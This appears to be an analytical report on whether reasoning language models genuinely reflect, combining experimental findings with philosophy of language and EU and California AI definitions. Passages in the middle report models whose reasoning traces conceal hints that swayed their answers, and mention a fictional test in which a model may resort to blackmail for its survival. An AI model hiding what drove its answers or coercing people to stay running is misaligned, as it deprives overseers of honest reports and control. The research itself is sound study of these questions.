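In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) tested whether models need words such as "wait", "hmm", "oops" and "alternatively". They suppressed about 30 of these "markers" in two ways. In the first, a prompt asked for formal language and named the words to avoid. In the second, software set the probability of completing a listed word to zero, so the model could not write it.

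The experiment used two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both had learned to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. The table shows the percentage of questions each small model answered correctly on the first attempt, with and without the software ban.

| Test | 1.5 billion, no ban | 1.5 billion, ban | 7 billion, no ban | 7 billion, ban |
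|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 28.0 | 28.5 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 7.7 | 8.9 | 38.7 | 41.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.1 | 10.1 | 21.6 | 23.4 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 78.6 | 75.6 | 91.2 | 89.5 |

Accuracy rose in five of the eight comparisons and fell in three, all in mathematics. Banning random words instead of the markers gave lower scores in all eight cases, so the effect does not come from banning words in general. Prompting the models to avoid the markers was less reliable than banning them, and in some cases the models wrote "wait" more often after being prompted to avoid it.

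Yu and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judge which responses contained checking. The larger of the two models still checked its work in many responses where it could not write markers such as "wait". In one, it wrote that there must be a mistake in its understanding, reread the problem, and changed its answer from 170 to 350.

The accuracy figures need more caution. The list includes ordinary words such as "I", "let" and "using", so the ban changed much more than the models' expressions of doubt. Responses were also limited to 4,096 tokens. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that another model of similar size used an average of 18,962 tokens on the same AIME problems. The ban may therefore have helped partly by making some responses short enough to finish.

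### What kinds of checking traces contain

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, looked at the content of traces instead of their vocabulary. They sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning, most of them written by DeepSeek-R1, into seventeen categories. Human experts labelled 9,841 of the steps and a language model labelled the rest. Four of the categories are kinds of reflection: looking for errors, asking what would have happened otherwise, working out why an attempt failed, and changing strategy.

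DeepSeek-R1 often checked for errors but much more rarely identified why an attempt had failed. In one of the better examples, it found that a triangle seemed to have a total area of 81 although one part had an area of 288. It traced the contradiction to coordinates meant only for drawing the diagram, stopped using them, and started again, which is revision by any ordinary standard. This example is more informative than the exact frequencies because the human and machine labels agreed less well for the rare kinds of reflection.

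### Does checking improve the answer?

A trace can contain a real check that makes no difference to the result. Kang and colleagues examined 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every line that proposed an answer, and counted everything after the first proposal as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. For most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first proposed answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

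These numbers make reflection look less useful than it is, because checking rarely changes an answer when the first one was usually right. A fairer measure is the share of wrong answers that further checking corrects. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, got 80.9% of its answers right on average when Kang and colleagues stopped it at its first proposed answer, and 84.7% when they let it finish. Continuing therefore removed about a fifth of the remaining errors but used about 43% more tokens. Oddly, the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

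Training models on traces with a lot of checking mainly improved their first answers. Kang and colleagues cut a set of traces after the first proposed answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and trained two ordinary language models on each version. Models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that the longer traces showed the models more ways to approach a problem. They found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, which raised one model's first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the benefit from later reflection by 0.1.

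But this definition misses any correction made before the first proposed answer. If a model makes a slip in the third line of its algebra and fixes it in the fifth, the study counts this as a good first try. The results therefore show that checking a finished answer contributes little, but leave open how much checking along the way contributes. *Thought Anchors* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that sentences such as "Wait..." make a model go back over earlier conclusions and raise its accuracy.

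Chen and colleagues found even less benefit from checking finished answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers this way, and all five corrections concerned the format. QwQ corrected none and replaced three right answers with wrong ones. The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of the models had failed to correct itself, cut the trace after the first wrong answer, and asked for fuller reflection, with instructions and examples showing how to look for the cause of a failure and change strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers, or 69%.

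This shows that the models could correct many mistakes that they normally left alone. But the researchers applied the instructions only to wrong answers, so the models had no chance to change right answers to wrong ones, and the result does not show how well they would do if nobody knew which answers were wrong. Some of the 43 might also have come out right on an ordinary second attempt. A better test would give the same instructions after both right and wrong answers, and compare the results with starting again.

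A newer model in the same study seems to check itself more effectively. MiniMax-M2 answered correctly 93.85% of the time, compared with 86.63% for DeepSeek-R1. Its successful traces contained a larger proportion of self-checking than its unsuccessful ones, which was not true of the older models. This correlation doesn't show that self-checking caused the success, and MiniMax-M2 still seldom identified why an attempt had failed.

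### Does the trace cause the answer?

To find out whether a model uses its reasoning trace, researchers change the trace and see whether the answer changes. The simplest change is to cut the trace short. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts a trace after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same confident answer after ten sentences as after all forty, it probably didn't need the last thirty. The study includes only traces that improved the answer, so it can locate the point where a useful trace stops helping, but it can't measure how often traces are useless from the start.

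Cutting a trace shows which steps a model can do without, but the model may still use those steps when they are there. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers replaced steps that had seemed dispensable when they cut the trace with the same amount of text from another problem's trace, and left everything else in place. Across 1,733 cases, this lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The same replacement elsewhere in the traces did reduce accuracy. So the models seem to have used only some of what they wrote.

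The exception was PrOntoQA, a test of chains of logical inference about made-up categories, where replacing the supposedly dispensable steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. Each step in these chains depends closely on earlier ones. A person is also more likely to need her notes when she has to keep track of several intermediate results.

The trace as a whole may matter even when changing one step has no effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that when researchers alter an important step, models can recover the right answer from the other steps. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by replacing a step with an incompatible one and letting the model rewrite the rest. On ten problems, their estimate of how necessary the steps were averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.88 after they pruned the traces.

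Handmade changes may also put words in the trace that the model would never have written. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore recommends having the model continue many times from the same point and comparing the continuations that contain a given idea with those that don't. In its comparison, handmade edits had small and unstable effects. The study also found that, in a fictional scenario where a model may resort to blackmail, sentences about the model's own survival had little effect on whether it did so. A motive written in the trace can thus contribute little to what the model does.

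Adding text can show that a model uses its trace even where removing text has no effect. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two other open models before letting them continue. Across 45,000 responses to 50 questions, it measured how often an expected item disappeared from the answer. The hints affected the answers, but the models did not admit this. However, an inserted sentence may have more influence than one the model would have written itself.

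Together, these experiments show that traces sometimes contribute to the answer, but not every step does. The results are also consistent with planning inside the network, as in the model that chose a rhyme before it began the line.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

A trace can help produce an answer without reporting everything that influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its trace acknowledged using the hint. On average, Claude's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

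So readers can't assume that a trace lists all the reasons for an answer, but the trace may still have affected the answer. A model might read the hint, write an argument that leans towards the hinted option, and then choose that option because of the argument. *Thought Branches* found evidence for something like this. Hints that a model never mentioned had a subtle, cumulative influence on its trace, and the influence persisted after the researchers removed the hint.

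The hint experiment is limited because its questions were short enough that the models may not have needed much written working. A model might also mention a hint more often if it could not reach the answer without it. Still, the result fits with earlier studies, which *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) describes as repeatedly finding a gap between the visible steps and the computation that produced the answer.

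### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, became the best-known criticism of reasoning models. The researchers tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless his own agent is there too.

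Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better. At medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed almost completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise to harder puzzles.

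Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the failures came mainly from the design of the tests. He credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, while he supplied the main idea and ran the experiments. His clearest objection is that the researchers tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, a version that has no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism and explains that a boat for three can take at most five pairs across, while a boat for four or more can take any number.

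Lawsen also argued that long puzzles test how much a model will write. At ten tokens a move, thirteen discs would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. He asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with fifteen discs, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He admitted that he had run too few trials for firm statistics. The program is also a common textbook exercise, so a model could reproduce it from memory, and a model that knows the procedure could still make mistakes when carrying it out.

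The token limit does not explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Eight discs take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size. Lawsen acknowledged these early failures and suggested that the models stop writing because they misjudge how much room they have. That could explain unfinished lists, but not illegal moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The token limit never cut off an answer in the baseline test, which counts against it as the main explanation.

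However, performance can collapse suddenly without a sudden change in reasoning. Suppose a solver gets each move right 99% of the time and never notices a mistake. It will finish five discs about 73% of the time, eight discs about 8% of the time, and ten discs almost never. A person working without pegs or paper might show a similar decline. But small independent slips can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always managed the 31 moves for five discs, yet it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that its training data contained fewer examples of that puzzle.

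Lawsen is therefore right about the impossible puzzles, and the Apple researchers are right that the models failed at some possible ones. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't show where later models would fail. They also don't settle whether the models reflect, since a person can reflect at length and still fail at a puzzle that is too hard.

The traces are more relevant to reflection. Shojaee and colleagues extracted every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its traces and checked it with a simulator. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tended to try wrong solutions first and reach the right one later, and on the hardest puzzles it often stuck to an early mistake. The traces from the medium puzzles are some of the better evidence for self-correction.

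### Does reflection need outside feedback?

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Mirror Loop* that a model cannot make progress by only rereading its own text. He says that reflection aimed at truth needs new evidence, such as another program's calculation or a fact from a reference book. Without it, the model may improve the wording and sound more confident while keeping the same mistakes. He allows that a chess program can improve its choice by searching, because the rules determine the result of each move.

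This is plausible for some questions. If a model has the wrong birth date for a minor composer, rereading its answer won't give it the right one. But this doesn't apply to every kind of mistake. A woman who adds up a restaurant bill a second time can correct her total without learning anything new about the prices. The rules of arithmetic constrain her as the rules of chess constrain the program, and a model can also apply the rules of arithmetic to its own working.

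The evidence also counts against the strict version of the view. Qwen3-8B removed about a fifth of its remaining errors by continuing after its first answer, without outside help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found correct solutions to medium puzzles after trying wrong ones, with no feedback from the simulator while it worked. The 43 corrections after wrong answers are weaker evidence, because the researchers supplied outside information by choosing when to intervene. A more modest version of the view is still plausible, in which outside feedback often helps and models can be poor at judging when their own answers need another look.

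### Human working by the same standard

People's checking also mostly confirms what they already have. In 2005, the psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues looked for eraser marks on 1,561 students' multiple-choice exams and found 3,291 changed answers, about two per student. Of the changes, 51% went from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong. The students gained from reconsidering, but they kept most of their answers, and keeping an answer doesn't mean they hadn't reflected on it. A high rate of confirmation is therefore poor evidence that the models don't reflect, though this comparison can't show that they do.

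People are also unreliable about what influenced them, like the shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had mattered. The comparison with the hint experiment is imperfect, because the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its trace before it answers. A closer parallel would be someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem. She might not mention a hint that influenced her, yet her spoken steps might still help her reach the answer. If we don't require her commentary to be complete to count her as reflecting, we can't require a model's trace to be complete either.

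When a person solves a problem silently, we still have reasons to believe that she checks her work, including our own experience of doing so. With a model, the written reasoning is often the main evidence of checking, so it matters more whether that text affects the answer.

### What the findings support

The experiments support the input-dependence reading most clearly, because changing a trace can change the answer. This reading hardly needed more support, since a model's answer already depends on the question. The experiments also show that the answer depends on the trace only some of the time.

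The evidence moderately supports the option-comparison reading. Models sometimes write out several solutions, reject some, and keep another, and on puzzles of medium difficulty the later solutions tend to be better. But the evidence does not include an experiment that changes the written evaluation of one option and shows that the model chooses differently because of that change.

Models sometimes find and correct mistakes in what they have written, which also supports the self-monitoring reading, at least at its lowest grade. Finding a mistake in their own output doesn't require the kind of access to internal states that the concept-injection experiments test for. The findings count against the stronger claim that a phrase such as "let me check" reliably indicates effective monitoring.

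The results are least favourable to the reasons reading if we take traces at face value. A model can be influenced by a hint it doesn't mention, and the motive it states in its trace may have little effect on what it does. So a written "because" does not establish that the model treated anything as a reason. It may still have done so, since people also act on reasons they don't mention, and none of these experiments shows whether a model took a premise as support or was merely influenced by it.

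All these tests measure words, answers and the effect of one on the other. If only conscious pondering counts as reflection, the tests cannot show whether a model reflects.

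## What would a useful definition have to do?

Two people could accept the result of every experiment on reasoning traces and still disagree about whether the models reflect. More experiments of the same kind may not help, so they should first find out whether they disagree about the models or only about the word "reflect".

### Disputes about words

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what some expression means. He discusses an example from the philosopher William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, so that the tree always stays between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel, though they agree on where both were at every moment. The man does if "go round" means being to the squirrel's north, east, south and west in turn. He doesn't if it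 means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, then behind it, then to its left, because the squirrel faces him the whole time.

A verbal dispute can still matter. Whether someone has broken a law may depend on what a word in it means, and calling an act "torture" changes how people react to it. Chalmers therefore suggests asking what depends on the answer. Nothing depends on whether the man went round the squirrel, but whether a chatbot thinks may matter more, since people who believe it does may trust its advice more or feel worse about insulting it.

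In a 1984 talk, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim. Russian has a verb, *plavat'*, that covers fish, swimmers and ships. A Russian and an English speaker could agree on how a submarine works and still describe it differently.

The submarine comparison fits a logic gate well but a reasoning model less well. Everyone knows what a gate does, and engineers understand how a submarine moves. But nobody knew whether a model's answer depended on its reasoning trace until researchers changed some traces and checked whether the answers changed.

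### Turing's replacement and Putnam's decision

Dijkstra aimed his remark at Alan Turing, although Turing had also wanted to get rid of the question "Can machines think?" In his 1950 paper, Turing called it "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He declined to define "machine" and "think" by surveying how people use the words, and replaced the question with one about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

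People can answer the new question by playing the game. But the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objects that Turing refused to settle the question by opinion poll and then relied on one anyway, because a machine does well if it fools enough interrogators. Harnad thinks a machine should be indistinguishable from a person to anyone, for a lifetime. He would also test more than conversation, such as the ability to go outside and report whether the moon is visible, which a machine limited to typed messages cannot do.

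Neither version of the test separates the five readings. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up its replies in a store of sensible conversations, could pass an hour of typed questioning without comparing any options. Shannon's chess program does compare options, but it would fail because it can't talk. Turing's question is useful for finding out whether a machine can converse like a person, but it doesn't help people who already agree that the machine can and disagree about whether it considered its replies.

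Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, imagined a robot called Oscar whose psychology matches a human being's. Oscar's internal states relate to one another, to what he senses and to what he does as a psychological theory says human states do. Putnam rejected arguments that Oscar must be conscious, that he can't be, and that nobody could ever know. He concluded that whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". People have to decide whether to treat robots like Oscar as fellow members of their linguistic community, and until they do, the statement that Oscar is conscious is neither true nor false.

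To support this, Putnam imagined that the robots build robots of their own. A robot philosopher knows how the new machines work, physically and psychologically, but still wonders whether they have sensations. Putnam thought we would see no reason to believe that some further fact is hidden from this philosopher, and that we are in the same position with Oscar. He preferred to count robots as conscious, because discriminating against them for having hard bodies seemed to him as silly as discriminating against people for their skin colour.

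Putnam used "conscious" to cover thoughts as well as feelings, attitudes and character traits, so his conclusion applies to thinking too. But it applies only to robots like Oscar, whose psychology Putnam stipulated to match ours. For a real machine, we would first have to find out how closely its psychology matches ours. A thermostat clearly falls short, and researchers are still finding out how closely language models match us.

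Many people will also doubt that a decision could settle whether Oscar feels pain. If he does, deciding that he doesn't wouldn't stop the pain. Rogers Albritton, who replied to Putnam at the same meeting, thought Putnam was "too ready to give robots the vote". Albritton also doubted some of the assumptions Putnam made about human psychology when describing the match.

### Banning the word "consider"

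Chalmers proposes a test for verbal disputes called the method of elimination. The people in the dispute stop using the disputed word and try to state their disagreement without it. If they can find a real disagreement that was part of the original one, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If they can't, it probably was. Two astronomers who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may find nothing left to argue about without the word "planet", because they agree about Pluto's size and orbit. People who argue about free will may find that they still disagree about whether anyone deserves blame.

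To apply the test to "consider", we also have to ban "think", "reflect", "deliberate", "ponder" and "take into account", or the speakers will just replace "consider" with a word that dictionaries define in the same terms. The two speakers from the beginning of this debate can then try again with the logic gate. One says that the gate's output changes when its inputs change, the other says that the gate isn't conscious and doesn't compare anything, and each accepts what the other says. They have nothing left to disagree about, so their dispute about the gate was verbal.

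If they turn to a reasoning model, they may disagree about all of these sentences:

- If someone replaced the middle of the trace with unrelated text, the answer would be the same.
- The model predicts how several options would turn out before it chooses one.
- There is something it is like to be the model while it writes the trace.

Researchers can test the sentence about the trace and have begun to test the one about options, but there is no agreed test for the one about experience. None of these disagreements is about the word "consider". The same two people can therefore have a verbal dispute about a gate and a real one about a language model, even if they use the same words in both. Chalmers argues more generally that whether a dispute is verbal depends on what the speakers already agree about, and not only on the sentence they are arguing over.

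Chalmers also describes a version of the test for questions such as "What is freedom?", which gives each side's definition its own numbered word. Suppose "consider₁" means having an output that depends on an input, and "consider₂" means pondering consciously. Both speakers can then agree that the gate considers₁ its inputs but does not consider₂ them. They may still disagree about whether only things that consider₂ deserve moral concern, or whether a machine has to consider₂ a patient's symptoms to give good medical advice. These questions are worth arguing about, but they were hidden in the original argument.

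A real disagreement can fail this test because the language has no other words for it. If a language's only moral word were "good", speakers who banned it could not state a moral disagreement, even though they would still have one. Chalmers expects this to happen in English only with words for especially basic concepts. "Conscious" may be one of them. If we ban it along with "aware", "experience", "feel" and "what it is like", someone who holds the conscious reading may be unable to say what a machine lacks. She could take this as a sign that she has reached a basic concept, but the test would not rule out the conclusion open to Georges Rey, who suspected that nothing is conscious, that she never had a clear claim.

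People can also be too quick to call a dispute verbal. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that anyone who makes this accusation against philosophers bears a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers tend to choose their words carefully. In the disagreement about inference, for example, Boghossian chose a notion that suits judgements about how rational people are, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum wanted one that covers quick, unconscious steps, so part of their difference is verbal. But even without the word "inference", we can ask whether people who draw a quick conclusion regard their premises as supporting it, which is a question about what happens in their minds.

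People who know they agree on the facts sometimes still argue about how everyone ought to use a word. Two sports journalists might disagree in this way about whether to call a racehorse an athlete. Banning the word would only stop them from discussing what they care about. They need reasons for preferring one use to another.

### Carnap's four standards

Rudolf Carnap proposed standards for such a choice in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one, and named four things that the replacement should have:

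- Similarity: it applies in most of the cases where people used the old concept, although considerable differences are allowed.
- Exactness: the rules for using it are clear.
- Fruitfulness: it figures in many general statements, such as scientific laws.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three standards permit.

Carnap's example was the word "fish", which people once used for almost any animal that lives in water, including whales. Although that concept was more familiar, zoologists adopted a narrower one that excludes whales and seals, because far more generalizations hold for all the animals in the narrower group. The narrator of *Moby Dick*, whom Chalmers quotes, admits that whales have lungs and warm blood but insists on calling them fish. On Carnap's view, the narrator knows the facts about whales but has chosen a concept that is less useful for zoology, though it may work well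 for someone who fishes or hunts at sea.

By these standards, the input-dependence reading is exact and simple, but not very similar to ordinary use, since hardly anyone would say that a rain barrel considers the rain. It isn't fruitful either, because rain barrels, logic gates and jurors have little in common beyond responding to something.

The conscious reading is much closer to what many people mean. But we don't know how to apply it confidently to an animal or a machine, so it is inexact in practice and its fruitfulness is hard to judge. The reasons reading also fits ordinary use, and it explains why we criticise people for jumping to conclusions. But it becomes exact only after someone chooses among the competing accounts of what it means to treat something as a reason.

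The option-comparison reading works fairly well as an account of deliberation about action. Its four parts are clear enough to look for in a program, and it lets us predict how a system will respond to some changes nobody prepared it for. But it fits deliberation about belief badly, and it counts a fairly simple thermostat as deliberating. The self-monitoring reading is equally exact only if its defender says whether a system must represent its own internal states or need only measure its own output.

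Carnap thought that an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false. If that is right, two people with different purposes could reasonably choose different readings, though they would still have to say what their purposes were.

### Eleven systems and five readings

The table below, drawn up for this report, applies the five readings to eleven systems. It covers what each system does on a particular occasion, not what it could do on another. The chess program is Shannon's. The person acting from habit is the driver who turns towards her closed office on a Saturday, and the person deliberating is the woman with a job offer in another city. A system counts as self-monitoring if it measures its own output and adjusts accordingly. "Contested" means the evidence is unclear or serious accounts of the reading give different answers.

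| System | Input-dependence | Option-comparison | Self-monitoring | Reasons | Conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Ordinary thermostat | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Predictive thermostat | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Self-tuning thermostat | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Calculator | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Chess program | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Language model answering directly | yes | contested | contested | contested | contested |
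| Reasoning model | yes | contested | yes | contested | contested |
| Rat at a choice point | yes | contested | contested | contested | contested |
| Person acting from habit | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Person deliberating | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The chess program fails the reasons reading on all three relevant accounts of inference. Boghossian excludes every computer, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require states with a sentence-like structure, and Buckner requires judgements based on similarity to earlier cases, which Shannon's program doesn't make. The "no" entries for simple devices on the conscious reading are very probable, but nobody has proved them.

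The reasoning model passes the self-monitoring reading because models sometimes find and correct mistakes in their own work. Its entry for option comparison is contested because the experiments have not shown that changing a model's written evaluation of an option changes its choice. The rat's entry is contested because the cells that seem to represent possible paths might not affect which path it takes.

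The readings can't be ranked in a single order from weaker to stronger. The predictive thermostat compares options without monitoring itself, and the self-tuning thermostat does the reverse. Rapaport placed thinkers on a scale from minimal to maximal, but such a scale needs a rule for weighing one ability against another. Counting the "yes" entries would rank the two thermostats equally, even though their abilities differ.

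The columns for reasons and consciousness are the same in every row, but only because of which systems are on the list. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a man who unconsciously concludes that his roommate is home has made an inference, so a reasons reading built on that account would include him, but the conscious reading would not. More cases like his would help in choosing between the two readings.

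The driver who acts from habit gets the same entries as the AND gate. This is acceptable if the table is used to judge whether she deliberated about the turn, but absurd if it is used to judge whether she is a thinker, since she could deliberate as soon as she noticed her mistake and the gate never could.

### Measuring what a criterion tells us

One can measure how well a criterion divides a list of systems. Suppose a friend secretly picks one of eight systems at random and says only whether it meets the criterion. If all eight meet it, the answer rules nothing out. If exactly four do, the answer cuts the possibilities from eight to four. In information theory, an answer that halves the possibilities gives one bit of information.

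In general, if a fraction p of the systems pass, the answer carries on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits,

where a term with p or 1 − p equal to 0 counts as 0. If every system passes, p is 1 and H is 0. If half of them pass, both terms are 0.5 and H is 1, which is the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry. The next table gives the figures for the eleven systems above. The ranges depend on how many of the contested entries turn out to be "yes".

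| Reading | Systems that pass | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Input-dependence | 11 of 11 | 0 |
| Option-comparison | 3 to 6 of 11 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Self-monitoring | 3 to 5 of 11 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Reasons | 1 to 4 of 11 | 0.44 to 0.95 |
| Conscious | 1 to 4 of 11 | 0.44 to 0.95 |

This quantifies the complaint that the input-dependence reading is too loose. Learning that one of these systems considers its inputs in that sense gives us no information about which system it is.

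The other figures are less meaningful than they look, because they depend on what is on the list. Adding eleven more kinds of logic gate would reduce the lower figure for option comparison from 0.85 to 0.57 without changing the criterion.

More basically, a good criterion must also predict something else that we care about. If four of eight systems had names with an even number of letters, dividing them on that basis would provide a full bit of information, but nobody would want to use that criterion.

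Suppose that four of the eight systems would cope with a change their designers never thought of. If a criterion picks out exactly those four, learning whether a system passes also tells us whether it would cope, which is another full bit. Now suppose that two of the four systems whose names have an even number of letters would cope, and so would two of the other four. Sorting the systems by this criterion also splits the list evenly, but the chance that a system would cope is one in two in either group. The number of letters therefore carries 0 bits about coping, so only the first criterion is useful to an engineer.

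The prediction should also go beyond the observation that led us to apply the criterion. If we say that a thermostat compares outcomes on the grounds that it responded to a price rise, it isn't very informative to predict that it will respond to another. But we can also predict that it will stop heating the house if its calendar shows the family is away, which the simple price switch does not do. Similarly, an animal that tracks its own uncertainty should do better when it can decline a test, as Hampton's monkeys did.

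Consciousness may predict little that we can measure in a machine, but it could still matter more than anything else in the table, because whether something can suffer affects how we should treat it. "Something else of interest" therefore has to include moral questions as well as behaviour.

### How the EU uses "infers"

Lawmakers face this problem in practice, because a law about certain machines has to say which ones it covers. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets rules for "AI systems" and, separately, for general-purpose AI models. It defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The definition, which has applied since 2 February 2025, doesn't mention thinking or reflection.

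A loose reading of "infers" could cover any program, and the law would then have the same problem that the logic gate creates for "consider". Boghossian's sense of the word would exclude every computer, so the rules for AI systems would apply to nothing.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) take a middle position. The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025 and adopted the guidelines on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

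According to the guidelines, "infers how to generate outputs" refers mainly to how people build a system. A system qualifies if its developers used machine learning, or if they encoded knowledge from which it draws conclusions, as in early programs for medical diagnosis. It doesn't have to keep learning after release, so a language model qualifies even though its weights stay the same during a chat. The Act doesn't cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

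The European Commission lists several kinds of system that may or do fall outside the definition:

- Systems that speed up or approximate well-established methods of mathematical optimisation, for example by estimating quantities for a physics simulation.
- Basic data processing, such as sorting a database, using a standard spreadsheet without AI features, or displaying sales figures in a chart.
- Programs based on classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding good solutions. The example is a chess program that uses minimax, the method in Shannon's design.
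- Simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

These exclusions do not follow any of the stricter readings in the table. Shannon's program compares options, but it is excluded. A spam filter that learned from labelled emails is an AI system, whether or not it compares anything. The definition would probably exclude a predictive thermostat if an engineer wrote all its rules, and include it if it had learned complicated patterns from smart meters and weather forecasts.

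The boundary is also hard to apply. The guidelines name "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something an AI system, yet a minimax chess program works by searching through moves. The guidelines exclude some systems partly because of their purpose, and others because their performance is so basic or because people have used them for many years. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained about this lack of precision in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), published the day after the Commission approved the draft. The Commission itself says that no exhaustive list is possible and that each system needs its own assessment.

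Some vagueness may be tolerable because the definition is only the first step. The Commission expects most AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, which concentrates on those that pose serious risks. But the risks to people do not always depend on how a system was developed, since a loan refusal based on a spreadsheet formula can be as unfair as one based on a neural network.

### How California treats a spreadsheet

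California's rules are based on the decision being made rather than the technique used. They cover automated decision-making technology, defined as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A business that uses it for a significant decision about someone's loan, housing, education, job or healthcare must tell the person beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

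According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, the rules took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

The rules exclude calculators, spreadsheets, spellcheckers and other ordinary tools, but only if they "do not replace human decisionmaking". A manager who uses a spreadsheet to add up expenses is not using automated decision-making technology. If the same program decides who gets a loan and nobody reviews the result, the exclusion no longer applies. An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, illustrates this with a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to choose which employees to dismiss.

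The final version leaves that example out. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* calls the examples unnecessary and explains that businesses still cannot avoid the rules by setting up one of the listed tools to make significant decisions without human involvement. The agency also deleted its definition of "artificial intelligence" because the rules no longer used the term.

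The earlier draft covered technology that substantially "facilitates" a human decision too. The final rules are narrower, so a great deal depends on what counts as human involvement. According to the text that the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, a human reviewer must do or have three things:

- Know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
- Review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to the decision.
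- Have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The following table compares how the two laws apply to a lender that assesses applications with either a standard spreadsheet formula or a trained neural network.

| Tool | Who reviews the result | AI system under the EU guidelines? | Automated decision-making technology in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | nobody | no | yes |
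| Spreadsheet formula | a manager who meets all three conditions | no | no |
| Neural network | nobody | yes | yes |
| Neural network | a manager who meets all three conditions | yes | no |

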